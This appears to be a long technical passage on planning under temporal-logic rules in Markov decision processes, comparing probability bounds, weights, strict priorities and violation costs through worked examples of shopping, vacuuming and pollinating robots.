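They tested the method on a nursery robot that has to check on a baby repeatedly, recharge after each visit, avoid a danger zone, and notify an adult if it disturbs the baby by lingering. On a grid of 20 cells, the automaton had 57 states and the product had 1,140, and the program took less than ten minutes. Running times are hard to predict. On a grid of 100 cells, the solver took 46 seconds when visiting the baby earned a reward of 10, and 5,092 seconds when it earned 50, with nothing else changed.

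Considering only deterministic policies guarantees that a best one exists, because the product has finitely many of them, but it can be far worse than the best randomised policy. In the charging example, if the automaton records only whether the robot has just charged, a deterministic policy for the product must either go to the charger whenever the robot is on the shop floor or never go at all. The best one that keeps the rule alternates between the two places and has a discounted return of 5.26, while the randomised policy that leaves for the charger with probability 0.01 has a return of 9.91. Adding a counter to the model can recover most of the lost return.

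### Accepting a chosen risk

A designer may instead require the rule to hold with probability at least $\tau$. For a task that ends, such as a shopping trip, one table of undiscounted visit counts is enough. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that the robot takes action $a$ in product state $s$, let $R(s,a)$ be the expected reward for doing so, and let $\beta(s)$ be 1 for the initial state and 0 for all others. For a safe rule, the problem is

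$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise } \; & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, R(s,a) \\
\text{subject to } \; & \sum_a x(s,a) = \beta(s) + \sum_{s',a'} x(s',a')\, P_\otimes(s',a',s) \quad \text{for every } s, \\
& \sum_{s,a} x(s,a) \Pr(\text{rule newly broken} \mid s,a) \le 1 - \tau, \\
& x(s,a) \ge 0,
\end{aligned}$$

where $s$ ranges over the states in which the task is still going on. The first constraint says that the robot leaves each state as often as it enters it. The second limits the total probability of a violation. Once a solver has found the counts, the policy chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a) / \sum_{a'} x(s,a')$. Fu and colleagues give the corresponding program for discounted reward, in which the inflow is multiplied by $\gamma$.

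Take the robot with 50 dollars, and set $\tau = 0.95$. As before, leaving with the unpaid trinket yields 50 on average and buying it first yields 30. The best solution has these counts:

| State inside the shop | Action | Expected count |
|---|---|---|
| Empty-handed | pickUp | 1 |
| Holding the unpaid trinket | buy | 0.95 |
| Holding the unpaid trinket | leaveStore | 0.05 |
| Holding the paid trinket | leaveStore | 0.95 |

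The expected reward is $0.95 \times 30 + 0.05 \times 50 = 31$. Any deterministic policy either steals on every trip, which breaks the bound, or never steals and earns at most 30. The optimal policy randomises because only a mixture of the two can steal exactly as often as the bound allows.

If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more positive variables than constraints. Each state the robot visits has one flow constraint and needs at least one action with a positive variable. The bound on violations adds one more constraint, so at most one state needs a second action. With a single bound, a planner can therefore always find an optimal policy that randomises in at most one product state.

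### Why the best policy may also need memory

Xuan and Wang study the case where both the constraint and the objective are co-safe formulas, so the reward is the probability of satisfying the objective. In their smallest example, a robot starts in one of two states, each with probability 0.5. Its objective is to reach a goal, and its constraint is to visit a checkpoint with probability at least 0.9.

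- From the first starting state, action $u$ leads to the goal, where the robot stays for ever. Action $v$ reaches a checkpoint with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. From this checkpoint, the robot returns to the starting state.
- From the second starting state, $u$ leads to the goal and $v$ to another checkpoint. The robot can't leave either of them.

In the first starting state, the robot can achieve both aims by choosing $v$ until it has visited the checkpoint and $u$ after that. In the second, it can achieve only one. To meet the bound, it must choose $v$ there with probability 0.8, since $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$. It then reaches the goal with probability $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$.

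No policy can do better, because the probabilities of reaching the goal and the checkpoint add up to at most 2 from the first starting state and at most 1 from the second, so at most 1.5 on average. A policy that reaches the checkpoint with probability 0.9 can therefore reach the goal with probability at most 0.6.

A deterministic policy has to choose $v$ in the second starting state, because choosing $u$ would make the probability of visiting the checkpoint at most 0.5. It therefore reaches the goal with probability at most 0.5. A memoryless policy must use the same action probabilities in the first starting state before and after visiting the checkpoint. If it never chooses $u$ there, it never reaches the goal from that state, but if it sometimes does, it may go to the goal too early and miss the checkpoint.

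Banning randomisation lowers the probability of reaching the goal more than banning memory does, however. Suppose a memoryless robot chooses $u$ in the first starting state with probability 0.001 each time. It visits the checkpoint first about 99 per cent of the time, and with a suitable mixture in the second state it meets the bound and reaches the goal with probability 0.595. Smaller probabilities of choosing $u$ bring this as close to 0.6 as the designer likes, as with the robot that rarely charges, but the robot takes longer. Even at 0.001, it makes an average of 1,000 choices in the first starting state before it heads for the goal, whereas the robot with memory makes 11. Banning randomisation instead lowers the probability of reaching the goal by 0.1, no matter how long the robot takes.

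### A policy with three modes

In the product MDP, the optimal policy can be stationary, and Xuan and Wang prove that it can take a simple form:

- Until the robot has satisfied either formula, it follows a mixed policy, which may randomise.
- Once it has satisfied the constraint, it switches to the policy that is most likely to achieve the objective.
- Once it has satisfied the objective, it switches to the policy that is most likely to satisfy the constraint.

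Switching does no harm because a satisfied co-safe formula stays satisfied, and the robot can then pursue only the other one. Before the switch, a policy more complicated than a stationary one has no advantage. Its effect on both probabilities depends only on its expected visit counts, and a stationary policy that chooses actions in proportion to those counts reproduces them. The standard theory of constrained MDPs uses the same argument but assumes discounting or a single set of target states. Here there are two sets, and what the robot does after reaching one still affects whether it reaches the other, so the proof treats the switch separately.

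To find the mixed policy, the planner first computes the two later policies by value iteration. Let $K$ be the set of product states in which the robot has satisfied neither formula but can still satisfy at least one. For a state $s'$ in which it has satisfied at least one, let $w_o(s')$ and $w_c(s')$ be the highest probabilities of satisfying the objective and the constraint from there. If neither formula is satisfied at the start, the linear program is

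$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s \in K,\, a,\, s'} x(s,a)\, P_\otimes(s,a,s')\, w_o(s') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s \in K,\, a,\, s'} x(s,a)\, P_\otimes(s,a,s')\, w_c(s') \ge \tau,$$

together with the flow constraints for the states in $K$. States from which the robot can satisfy neither formula stay out of $K$ because it could loop in them for ever, which would make the visit counts infinite.

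Xuan and Wang tested the method on a 4-by-5 grid. The objective was to visit cell A and then cell B, and the constraint was to visit cell C. The routes to B and C run through narrow corridors between barriers that permanently trap the robot. In the corridors, each move goes as intended with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1.

The constraint is feasible for values of $\tau$ up to 0.64. Up to about 0.21, the policy that is best for the objective already meets the constraint, so adding it does not worsen the objective. These numbers fit the slip probabilities, since two risky moves succeed with probability $0.8^2 = 0.64$ and seven succeed with probability $0.8^7 \approx 0.21$. Seven moves would be enough for a robot to reach B, climb back out of the corridor and go down the other one to C.

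Between these two values, the mixed policy randomises only in cell A, where the robot chooses which way to go. Raising $\tau$ changes only the probabilities in that cell. Solving one linear program took about 0.002 seconds, but speed on a grid this small is weak evidence of how the method would perform on large problems.

### Choosing the bound

If $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability with which any policy can keep the rule, a designer who requires the rule to be kept with probability at least $\tau$ allows avoidable violations with probability up to $p_{\max} - \tau$. A designer who wants to allow only unavoidable violations should compute $p_{\max}$ first and use it as the bound.

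If some avoidable risk is acceptable, the designer can solve the program for a range of bounds and see how much expected reward is lost by tightening each one slightly. The richer robot's best expected reward is $30 + 20(1 - \tau)$, so each percentage point of permitted theft earns it 20 cents. Most shopkeepers would refuse this trade, which is easier to see from the 20 cents than from the figure 0.95. A fine of 20 for every theft would make stealing and buying equally good for the robot. In larger problems, the reward lost per percentage point can change with the bound, but it never falls as the bound gets stricter, because the planner first gives up the violations that add the least reward.

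A bound on the probability of keeping the rule also needs a time period. If a robot keeps the rule with probability 0.95 on each trip, independently of the others, its chance of completing a hundred trips without breaking it is only $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$. To achieve 0.95 over the hundred trips, it would need about 0.9995 on each. If a robot runs forever with a fixed positive risk per day, the probability that it never breaks the rule is 0.

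If the rule instead covers all hundred trips together, with a bound of 0.95, the robot's best policy is to choose at random before the first trip, stealing on every trip with probability 0.05 and otherwise never stealing. The expected number of thefts is five, the same as with a bound of 0.95 on each trip, but they all fall on the same shop. One theft and a hundred thefts both count as a single violation, so a designer who cares about the number of thefts has to measure it separately.

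### When no policy meets the bound

The planner can detect an impossible bound before it solves the constrained problem. Xuan and Wang's algorithm computes the highest probability of satisfying the constraint and returns "infeasible" if that probability is below $\tau$. With the unreliable card reader, for instance, the robot can complete its errand honestly with probability at most 0.875, so no policy can meet a bound of 0.9.

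The simplest response is to replace the bound with the highest attainable probability and maximise reward among the policies that attain it, as Ding and Smith do for cost per cycle. This seems reasonable if the bound drops from 0.9 to 0.875, but if it drops to 0.2, the robot probably shouldn't set out at all. The designer should therefore decide in advance how low the bound may go, and the program should report the attainable probability rather than lower the bound silently.

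Since the robot can always keep the prohibition, a designer can require it to do so with probability 1 and lower the probability bound only for the errand. If its card is blocked, the robot then goes home empty-handed without breaking the prohibition.

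## Weights and priorities: deciding which objective gives way

A probability bound limits how much a planner may sacrifice one rule for reward. A designer with several rules and several errands also has to decide which to sacrifice when the robot can't satisfy them all. The ShopWorld planner of 2020 takes two numbers for each specification, a priority and a weight. The priority ranks the specification, and the weight sets how it trades off against others of the same priority. A loss at a higher priority outweighs any gain at lower ones.

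### From scores to a ranking of plans

Kasenberg and colleagues list a finished trip's scores on all the specifications in a satisfaction vector. An achieved goal scores 1, a broken rule scores −1, and anything else scores 0. A failed goal and an intact rule can both score 0 because only the differences between plans matter, and these would be the same if an intact rule scored 1 and a broken one 0.

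Take the shop that sells glasses and a watch, and a robot that can afford either item but not both. Its owner wants the watch twice as much as the glasses. The satisfaction vector lists the errand for the glasses, the errand for the watch, the prohibition for the glasses and the prohibition for the watch, in that order. The weights are $w = (1, 2, 1, 1)$ and the priorities are $z = (0, 0, 1, 1)$, where a higher number means a higher rank. A preference matrix has one column for each specification and one row for each rank, and it holds each weight in the row for that specification's rank:

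$$P_{z,w} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The paper sets the number of rows equal to the highest priority, which would give one row here, but the matrix needs one more because the ranks start at 0. Multiplying the matrix by a satisfaction vector gives one weighted sum for each rank.

| Plan | Satisfaction vector | Sum at rank 0 | Sum at rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
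| Leave with nothing | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the glasses | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Buy the watch | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Buy the watch and steal the glasses | (1, 1, −1, 0) | 3 | −1 |
| Steal both | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 3 | −2 |

The planner compares these sums from the highest rank down and stops at the first difference. Both plans that involve theft are eliminated at rank 1. The other three tie there, and buying the watch is the best of them at rank 0. If all four specifications had the same rank, the totals would be 0, 1, 2, 2 and 1, and the planner would have no basis for choosing between buying only the watch and buying it while also stealing the glasses.

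When outcomes depend on chance, the planner averages the vector over the trajectories a policy can produce. The average for a goal is the probability of achieving it, and the average for a rule is minus the probability of breaking it.

The reward for each step is the change in score, so it becomes a vector too. Value iteration works as before, except that it stores one expected total for each rank and compares actions from the top rank down.

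### The robot that cannot pay

The robot with 20 dollars and one trinket on the shelf has two serious options, leaving empty-handed or stealing the trinket. With scores written as (errand, rule against stealing), leaving scores (0, 0) and stealing scores (1, −1). If both specifications have the same rank, with weights $w_e$ for the errand and $w_r$ for the rule, leaving is worth 0 and stealing is worth $w_e - w_r$, so stealing is better only when $w_e > w_r$.

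With $z = (0, 1)$, stealing scores $-w_r$ at rank 1 and leaving scores 0, so as long as $w_r$ is positive, the robot never steals, however large $w_e$ is. The scheme allows weights of zero, and a rule with weight zero has no effect even at the top rank.

An ordinary reward, such as the small penalty per step that stops the robot from wasting time, can be added as another objective ranked below all the specifications. Ranks can't be negative, so the reward takes rank 0, the errand moves up to rank 1 and the prohibition to rank 2.

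The lowest rank suits a reward that is only needed to break ties, but not one that measures money. If the reward is the cash the robot brings home, and the errand outranks it, the robot will pay 50 dollars for a trinket its owner values at 10. A designer who cares about the price should rank the errand and the cash equally and set the errand's weight to the trinket's value in dollars.

When outcomes are random, two policies also rarely have exactly the same probability of completing the errand. Suppose the card reader at one till fails with probability 0.1, and the reader at another, which has an hour's queue, fails with probability 0.099. A robot that ranks the errand above the step penalty will queue for an hour to raise its chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point.

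Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, describe an extreme case of this. They plan with ranked moral theories and worry about an investment system that gives to charity until the business is bankrupt. Their solution is to set a budget for the expected non-moral cost and choose the most ethical policy within it. This protects the lower objective up to a fixed amount, which strict ranking cannot do.

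### How many rules a thief breaks

The effect of a weight also depends on how the designer counts violations. Suppose a shop contains eleven items that the robot can't afford, and each item it brings home is worth 1. If a single prohibition with weight 10 covers the whole shop, stealing everything earns 11 and incurs a penalty of 10, so the robot steals everything. With ten items it would be indifferent, and with nine it wouldn't steal.

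If each item has its own copy of the prohibition, also with weight 10, every theft brings a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10. Stealing all eleven items is then worth $11 - 110 = -99$, and any weight above 1 deters theft, however many items the shop sells. The variable ⟨*x*⟩ in violation enumeration language provides these separate copies. They also help under strict priority, because further thefts still count after an accidental one.

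In the shoplifting example, copies of the rule therefore solve most of the problem of an unknown number of objects, without the need for priorities. The case for priorities is stronger when one violation makes many gains possible. Suppose the owner has already paid for some parcels, but they are in a storeroom that the robot must not enter. A single forbidden entry would let it collect them all, so the rule's weight has to exceed the total weight of the parcels. The designer may not know that total in advance, but giving the rule higher priority than the parcels works however many there are.

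Most people wouldn't let a robot into the storeroom for the sake of one parcel, but might for a thousand. Unlike a priority, a weight can express this preference, but it also commits the designer to an exact rate of exchange, which can be hard to accept when the stakes are high. Kolker and colleagues illustrate this with a scale on which an injury has utility −10 and a death −100. On this scale ten injuries are as bad as one death, which they say does not match intuition.

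### When every trip carries a small risk

In these examples the robot can be sure of keeping the rule. Suppose instead that the till sometimes fails to register a payment and the robot cannot tell. Even a robot with enough money then has probability $p$ of leaving with an unpaid trinket. Shopping has the expected vector $(1, -p)$, and walking straight out has $(0, 0)$.

With weights, shopping is better whenever $w_e > p\,w_r$. With strict priority, the planner compares $-p$ with 0 at the top rank, so it rejects shopping whenever $p > 0$.

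The ratio $w_e / w_r$ therefore has a practical meaning: it is the largest risk of accidental theft that the designer will accept for one errand. If $w_e = 1$ and $w_r = 1{,}000$, the robot with 50 dollars goes shopping as long as $p$ is below 0.001. The robot with 20 dollars still doesn't steal, since stealing is worth $1 - 1{,}000$. (Researchers have also tried to infer weights from observed behaviour.)

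Kasenberg and colleagues note that a designer could imitate a higher priority by giving a specification more weight than all the lower ones together. This works when the robot controls the outcome. If there is one errand of weight 1, a weight of 2 on the rule prevents deliberate theft. But if shopping has a probability $p$ of breaking the rule, that weight lets the robot shop at any $p$ below 0.5, whereas strict priority would forbid shopping at any $p$ above 0. To match strict priority at $p = 0.0001$, the rule needs a weight of more than 10,000.

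For any finite MDP, some finite weight matches strict priority exactly. The product MDP has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so there is a smallest non-zero difference in risk between them, and a large enough weight makes even that difference outweigh any difference in reward. But the weight depends on the probabilities in that shop, so the designer would have to recompute it for each new shop.

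In the scheme of Kasenberg and colleagues, strict priority rules out only avoidable risk. If every policy has at least a 1 per cent chance of breaking the rule, the planner accepts a policy with a 1 per cent chance and rejects one with a 1.01 per cent chance. Kolker and colleagues also define a stricter "absolute" moral theory, on which any non-zero probability of breaking the law counts as breaking it. When no policy is free of risk, a 1 per cent chance of theft is equivalent to certain theft under such a theory, so choosing between them requires another theory.

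Their test case shows the harm ranking can do when lives are at risk. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin, and his neighbour Carla has some that he could steal. Without insulin he has a 0.6 probability of dying in every ten-minute step, and the next delivery is 200 minutes away. Carla's probability of dying without hers is 0.1 per step. When Carla's life ranks above Hal's, the planner allows no risk to her, so it keeps him at home, where his chance of surviving the twenty steps until the delivery is about one in 90 million.

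Frank Jackson and Michael Smith discuss this problem for absolute moral rules in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Nearly everything we do has some tiny chance of causing a grave wrong. If an absolute rule forbids every act with such a chance, it forbids almost everything. If it forbids only acts whose chance is above some threshold, two acts can each be permissible even though doing both is not.

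The shop example illustrates the second half of the dilemma. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and each trip has a 0.04 risk of an unpaid exit. Each trip passes on its own, but the chance of at least one unpaid exit in two trips is $1 - 0.96^2 = 0.0784$, which exceeds the threshold.

### Slack, thresholds and large weights

A defender of thresholds can reply that the rule applies to each choice separately, and that nobody chooses the pair of trips. This may be reasonable for a person, but it is less convincing for a planner, which chooses a policy for all the trips at once. It would also let a designer get any risk past the threshold by dividing a task into enough parts. A threshold on the whole period avoids this, but then whether today's trip is allowed depends on how many more trips the robot will make.

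Another option is to allow some slack. The planner finds the lowest attainable risk at the top rank, keeps every policy whose risk is within a small margin of it, and uses the next rank to choose among them. With a margin of 0.001, the robot may shop at $p = 0.0005$. Unlike a fixed threshold, a margin still leaves some policies to choose from when every policy is risky. But it shares a weakness with the probability bounds of the previous section, because the robot that can't pay may use up the margin by deliberately stealing once in a thousand trips.

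Kolker and colleagues exclude randomised policies, partly for simplicity and partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. In ShopWorld this would prevent occasional theft, since a deterministic policy there steals either always or never. In a busier shop, a deterministic policy could still steal occasionally, for example only when the first three customers all wear hats.

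Large finite weights treat repeated trips consistently. If one trip is worth $w_e - p\,w_r$, and each trip has its own errand and its own copy of the rule, a hundred trips are worth a hundred times as much, so the robot shops either every time or never. An absolutist would correctly object that the rule is no longer absolute. In the storeroom example, if the rule has a weight of 1,000, then 1,001 parcels of weight 1 justify a violation that is certain to happen.

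Priorities therefore suit environments in which the robot can keep the rule with certainty, or at least without giving up everything else. ShopWorld is one such environment, and the honest robot loses nothing under a strict ranking there. Weights suit environments in which small risks are everywhere and the designer can limit the reward from a single violation. If neither description fits, the designer can put a probability bound on the rule and use weights only for the errands, though this allows some deliberate violations.

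### Which compromises a weighted sum can find

Suppose two customers ask the robot for help just before the shop closes. It can serve the first, with scores (1, 0), serve the second, with scores (0, 1), or hurry between them and serve each with probability 0.45. Hurrying looks like a fair compromise, and neither of the other plans is better for both customers.

No weighted sum makes the third plan the best choice. With weights $w$ and $1 - w$, the three plans are worth $w$, $1 - w$ and 0.45, and the larger of $w$ and $1 - w$ is always at least 0.5.

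A robot that tosses a fair coin to decide whom to serve scores (0.5, 0.5), which is better for both customers than hurrying. So if policies may randomise, excluding hurrying, as the weighted sum does, is correct. Without randomisation, no other plan beats hurrying, but it still doesn't maximise the weighted sum for any choice of weights.

Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues worked out the general theory for policies that may randomise in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008). They call a vector of probabilities, one for each formula, achievable if some policy satisfies every formula with at least its listed probability. An achievable vector is on the Pareto curve if no other achievable vector raises one probability without lowering another.

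In their small example, one choice among three actions decides the probabilities of reaching two targets:

| Action | Probability of reaching target 1 | Probability of reaching target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.6 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| $a_3$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

By choosing at random between actions, the agent can achieve any weighted average of these vectors. The Pareto curve therefore consists of two line segments, one from (0.6, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and one from there to (0, 0.8). This time the compromise $a_3$ is a corner of the curve. It beats $a_1$ when target 2 has more than a fifth of target 1's weight, and beats $a_2$ when target 2 has less than five thirds of target 1's weight.

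The achievable vectors form a convex shape with flat sides, so every point on the curve is optimal for some choice of weights. But a planner that maximises a weighted sum usually returns a corner, because the points between two corners are optimal only at the one weight ratio where the corners tie. Increasing the weight of target 2 from 0.3 to 1.5 times that of target 1 changes nothing, but a small further increase makes the agent abandon target 1. A designer who wants the point (0.55, 0.25), halfway between $a_1$ and $a_3$, can specify it with a probability bound on target 1.

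Strict priority also leads to a corner. If target 1 has priority, the planner chooses $a_1$ and never reaches target 2, even though giving up 0.1 on target 1 would gain 0.5 on target 2. A slack of 0.1 produces this trade, and a slack of 0.05 gives (0.55, 0.25).

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives* (2021) applies strict ranking to the objectives of agents that learn by trial and error, which can concern the infinite future. The agent should maximise the probability of satisfying the first objective, then, among the policies that are best for the first, the probability of satisfying the second, and so on. The paper suggests ranking critical requirements first, functional ones second and the rest last.

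A best policy always exists for such a list, because the achievable set includes its boundary. By contrast, no policy was best for the robot that had to keep recharging for ever and earned a reward on the shop floor, because its task combined an infinite-horizon rule with a reward. This difficulty doesn't arise when the objective at every rank is the probability of a formula.

A designer who doesn't know which weights to use could pick a point from the whole Pareto curve. This can be impractical even for two targets, because Etessami and colleagues prove that an MDP with $n$ states can have a curve with $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$ corners, more than any polynomial in $n$. They instead approximate the curve with a list of achievable vectors such that, for every achievable vector $r$, some vector $t$ on the list satisfies $r \le (1 + \varepsilon)\,t$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a designer who picks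 from the list loses at most about 1 per cent on any formula. Computing the list takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP and in $1/\varepsilon$.

Neither the weights nor the curve reflects how often the goals are met together. A robot that tosses a coin each evening to choose which of two customers to serve scores (0.5, 0.5), and so does one that serves both customers on half the evenings and neither on the rest. If it matters that the same trip satisfies both goals, the designer has to add a further specification that joins the two formulas with "and".

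### When the designer will not rank everything

Weights and priorities both assume that the designer can compare any two specifications. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024), in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, drop this assumption because people may lack the time, the information or a common basis for comparing two outcomes. Their planner accepts a partial order, which may leave some pairs unranked. They write formulas in LTLf, the version of linear temporal logic for finite sequences.

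Suppose the robot's owner prefers both items to either one, and either one to nothing, but does not rank the glasses against the watch. Comparing two trips is then easy, but comparing two policies is not, because each policy gives a probability distribution over the four outcomes. Rahmani and colleagues take three ways of comparing distributions from the mathematics of ordered sets and show with a four-outcome example that the three can give different results. In the shop version of that example, the robot under policy A brings home only the glasses with probability 0.5, only the watch with probability 0.3 and nothing with probability 0.2. Under policy B, it brings home both with probability 0.3, only the glasses with probability 0.2 and nothing with probability 0.5.

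| Probability of bringing home | Policy A | Policy B | Orders that use this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both items | 0 | 0.3 | Weak, strong |
| Both, or only the glasses | 0.5 | 0.5 | Weak, weak*, strong |
| Both, or only the watch | 0.3 | 0.3 | Weak, weak*, strong |
| At least one item | 0.8 | 0.5 | Weak*, strong |

A policy is better under an order if it is at least as good in every row that the order uses and better in at least one. B is better under the weak order, A is better under the weak* order, and neither is better under the strong order. The weak order leaves out the last row, so it does not suit an owner who most wants to avoid an empty-handed robot. The owner's ranking of the four outcomes does not determine which order to use, because that is a choice about risk.

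To plan, Rahmani and colleagues turn each row into an objective and look for a policy on the Pareto curve. They prove that no policy is better under the chosen order than one on this curve. The curve usually contains many policies, so their program picks one by assigning weights to the objectives. These weights settle the question that the owner declined to answer, but only among undominated policies.

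Their experiment shows how much depends on the answer. A bee-like robot has to pollinate flowers on a battery that lasts 12 steps, while rain and a roaming bird get in its way. The gardener most wants it to pollinate the tulips and then another kind of flower. His next choices are pollinating only the tulips and pollinating two kinds starting with daisies or orchids, which he does not rank against each other. He likes every other outcome least. For each order, the team drew 1,000 weight vectors at random.

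Because the best outcome counts towards all three objectives of the weak order, its total value is always 1, and the weights in effect set the values of the two unranked outcomes. When these values were 0.122 for only the tulips and 0.412 for two kinds, the robot achieved only the tulips with probability 0.181 and two kinds with probability 0.689. When the values were 0.349 and 0.223, the probabilities were 0.741 and 0.011.

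The same weights can also lead to opposite behaviour in a different environment. With equal weights on the three objectives and perfectly reliable movement, the robot pollinated only the tulips with probability 0.699, and pollinated two kinds of flower, starting with one other than the tulips, with probability 0.053. When its moves went as intended only 70 per cent of the time, these probabilities became 0.120 and 0.821. A designer who tunes weights in a simulator should therefore recheck the robot's behaviour under realistic conditions.

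Rahmani and colleagues also judge a trip only by the most preferred formulas it satisfies. If the errand for the glasses ranks above the errand for the watch, bringing home both is no better than bringing home the glasses alone, whereas a weighted sum would count both. An owner who wants both has to write a formula that requires both and rank it at the top, as in the example above.

Kolker and colleagues let moral theories share a rank without specifying how to convert one theory's values into another's. For each possible outcome of a policy, their planner checks whether someone looking back would have grounds for regret. Regret is justified under a theory if another policy could have led to a better outcome by that theory's standards and was also the better choice in advance. The planner then picks the policy with the lowest probability of regret, summed across the theories.

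In a two-hour version of the insulin case, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour he waits, so he dies with probability $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$. If he steals, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with 0.15, only Carla dies with 0.15, and both die with 0.1. If each death counts as −10, stealing has an expected utility of −5 and waiting has −8.4. Stealing therefore maximises utility, but an absolute rule against theft favours waiting.

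If the two theories share a rank, waiting leads to regret whenever Hal dies, which happens with probability 0.84. Stealing leads to regret with probability 1, because it breaks the law in every outcome. The planner therefore recommends waiting. The result would not change if each death counted as −1,000, because the method considers only which outcome is better, not by how much. This means the designer doesn't need to set an exchange rate, but a trivial advantage can count as much as a life.

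In the 200-minute version, adding the absolute rule at the same rank does not change Hal's decision to steal. The probability of regret rises only from 0.109 to 0.237, presumably because he often dies before he reaches the insulin and so never commits the theft. The rule against theft therefore has less influence on plans that are less likely to succeed.

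## Measuring how badly a rule is broken

The designer has to decide what counts as one violation, as well as how much weight to give it. In the 2020 ShopWorld planner, a broken rule scores −1 permanently, because the automaton for the prohibition cannot leave the state Violated. Suppose the robot leaves the shop with a watch, notices outside that the till failed to register its payment, and can walk back in. Returning the watch would not improve its score on the prohibition, and each step carries a small penalty, so going home is the better plan.

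The violation cost can instead grow with the number of stolen objects, as with the costly variables of Kasenberg and colleagues, or with the number of time steps the robot spends outside with unpaid-for objects. A designer can also combine the two.

| What the robot does | Once | Per object | Per time step | Per object and time step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the watch back after 3 steps outside | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
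| Keeps the watch for 100 steps | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Leaves with the watch and the glasses, and takes both back after 3 steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Only a cost that grows with time gives the robot a reason to return the watch to the shop. Even this cost can understate the harm. If the robot drops the watch on the pavement after one step, *holding* becomes false and the cost stops at 1, although the shop may have lost the watch for good.

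### Suspending a norm for a while

Kasenberg and Scheutz built their 2018 planner around a cost per time step. Each norm consists of an LTL formula and a weight $w_i$. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also decides for each norm whether to keep or suspend it. If it keeps the norm, the automaton reads the next label as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton ignores the label and stays in its current state, and the agent incurs the cost $w_i$. The violation cost of a whole trajectory is

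$$\text{Viol} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \sum_{i \text{ suspended at } t} w_i .$$

For example, suppose the robot is outside with the unpaid watch at steps 5, 6 and 7 and back in the shop at step 8. It suspends the prohibition three times, and the automaton stays in the state In force throughout. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the total penalty is $(0.99^5 + 0.99^6 + 0.99^7)\,w \approx 2.82\,w$. The penalty for keeping the watch forever would be $0.99^5 w / 0.01 \approx 95.1\,w$, so the robot now has a reason to return.

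This works only because *leftStore* and *holding* describe lasting conditions. If the designer had used *exitWithItem*, which is true only at the step when the robot walks out, the theft would require only one suspension, and keeping the watch would add no further penalty.

The planner calculates a policy in three stages:

1. It builds the product of the environment and all the norms' automata. With $n$ norms, each ordinary action has $2^n$ versions, one for each combination of keep and suspend. An extra step before the start lets the agent suspend a norm for the very first label.
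2. It finds the accepting end components. Within each one, value iteration finds the lowest expected violation cost of staying there.
3. A second round of value iteration covers the rest of the product. It starts from the costs just found for states in the end components and from the maximum cost, $\sum_i w_i/(1-\gamma)$, for all others. A state from which the agent cannot reach any accepting end component keeps the maximum, so the agent avoids it.

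In the second stage, the actions that minimise violations may never lead to a state that an automaton has to visit infinitely often. One remedy is to take a random permitted action with a small probability $\varepsilon$, which makes the robot visit every state repeatedly but sometimes adds unnecessary violations. Kasenberg and Scheutz had better results by searching for end components a second time, using only the actions that minimise violations, and this was enough in every environment they tried.

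There is one more step while the agent is acting, because it has to choose between keep and suspend before it knows how its action will turn out. If it keeps the prohibition and then finds itself outside with an unpaid watch, the automaton moves to Violated, and the agent can never reach an accepting end component from there. The agent is therefore allowed to revise its past choices. After each step, it lists the product states that some sequence of keep and suspend choices could have produced, given what actually happened. For each such state $x$, it works out the cost $C_t(x)$ of the cheapest sequence, and it continues from the state that minimises

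$$C_t(x) + \gamma^{t+1}\,\text{Viol}^*(x),$$

where $\text{Viol}^*(x)$ is the expected violation cost from then on. In effect, the robot with the unpaid watch decides that it suspended the prohibition at the door. It accepts the cost of that step and carries on with the rule in force.

The value iteration does not seem to account for these revisions, so it overstates the cost of taking a risk. Suppose an action has a 0.001 chance of breaking a single norm of weight $w$ for one step. With a revision afterwards, the expected cost is $0.001\,w$. In advance, the planner can either suspend the norm, which costs $w$ for certain, or keep it and face a 0.001 chance of the maximum cost, which is $100\,w$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. It therefore values the risk at about $0.1\,w$, which is 100 times the expected cost with a revision.

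Suspension also works better for prohibitions than for errands. If the robot suspends F (*leftStore* ∧ *holding*), the automaton stays in Pending, which is not an accepting state, so the robot still has to complete the errand, however large a penalty it incurs. With 20 dollars, it can satisfy the acceptance conditions only by stealing, whatever the weights. The 2020 planner avoids this by giving an unfinished errand a score of 0.

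### The vacuum robot

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in a home with two rooms. A person wanders between the rooms, changing rooms with probability 0.125 per step. The robot has a limited battery, which it can recharge, and a limited amount of "health", which it cannot restore. It has up to four norms:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
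| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

The discount factor is 0.99. In the first scenario, the robot has only the cleaning norm, which it can't fully satisfy because the person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. It vacuums for as long as it can and then suspends the norm while it recharges. If it never recharged, it would eventually have to suspend the norm permanently.

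The other three scenarios present the robot with a conflict:

| Situation | What the robot does | Cost | Alternative | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot evaporates in three steps | Waits | 2.9701 | Vacuums the puddle | 200 |
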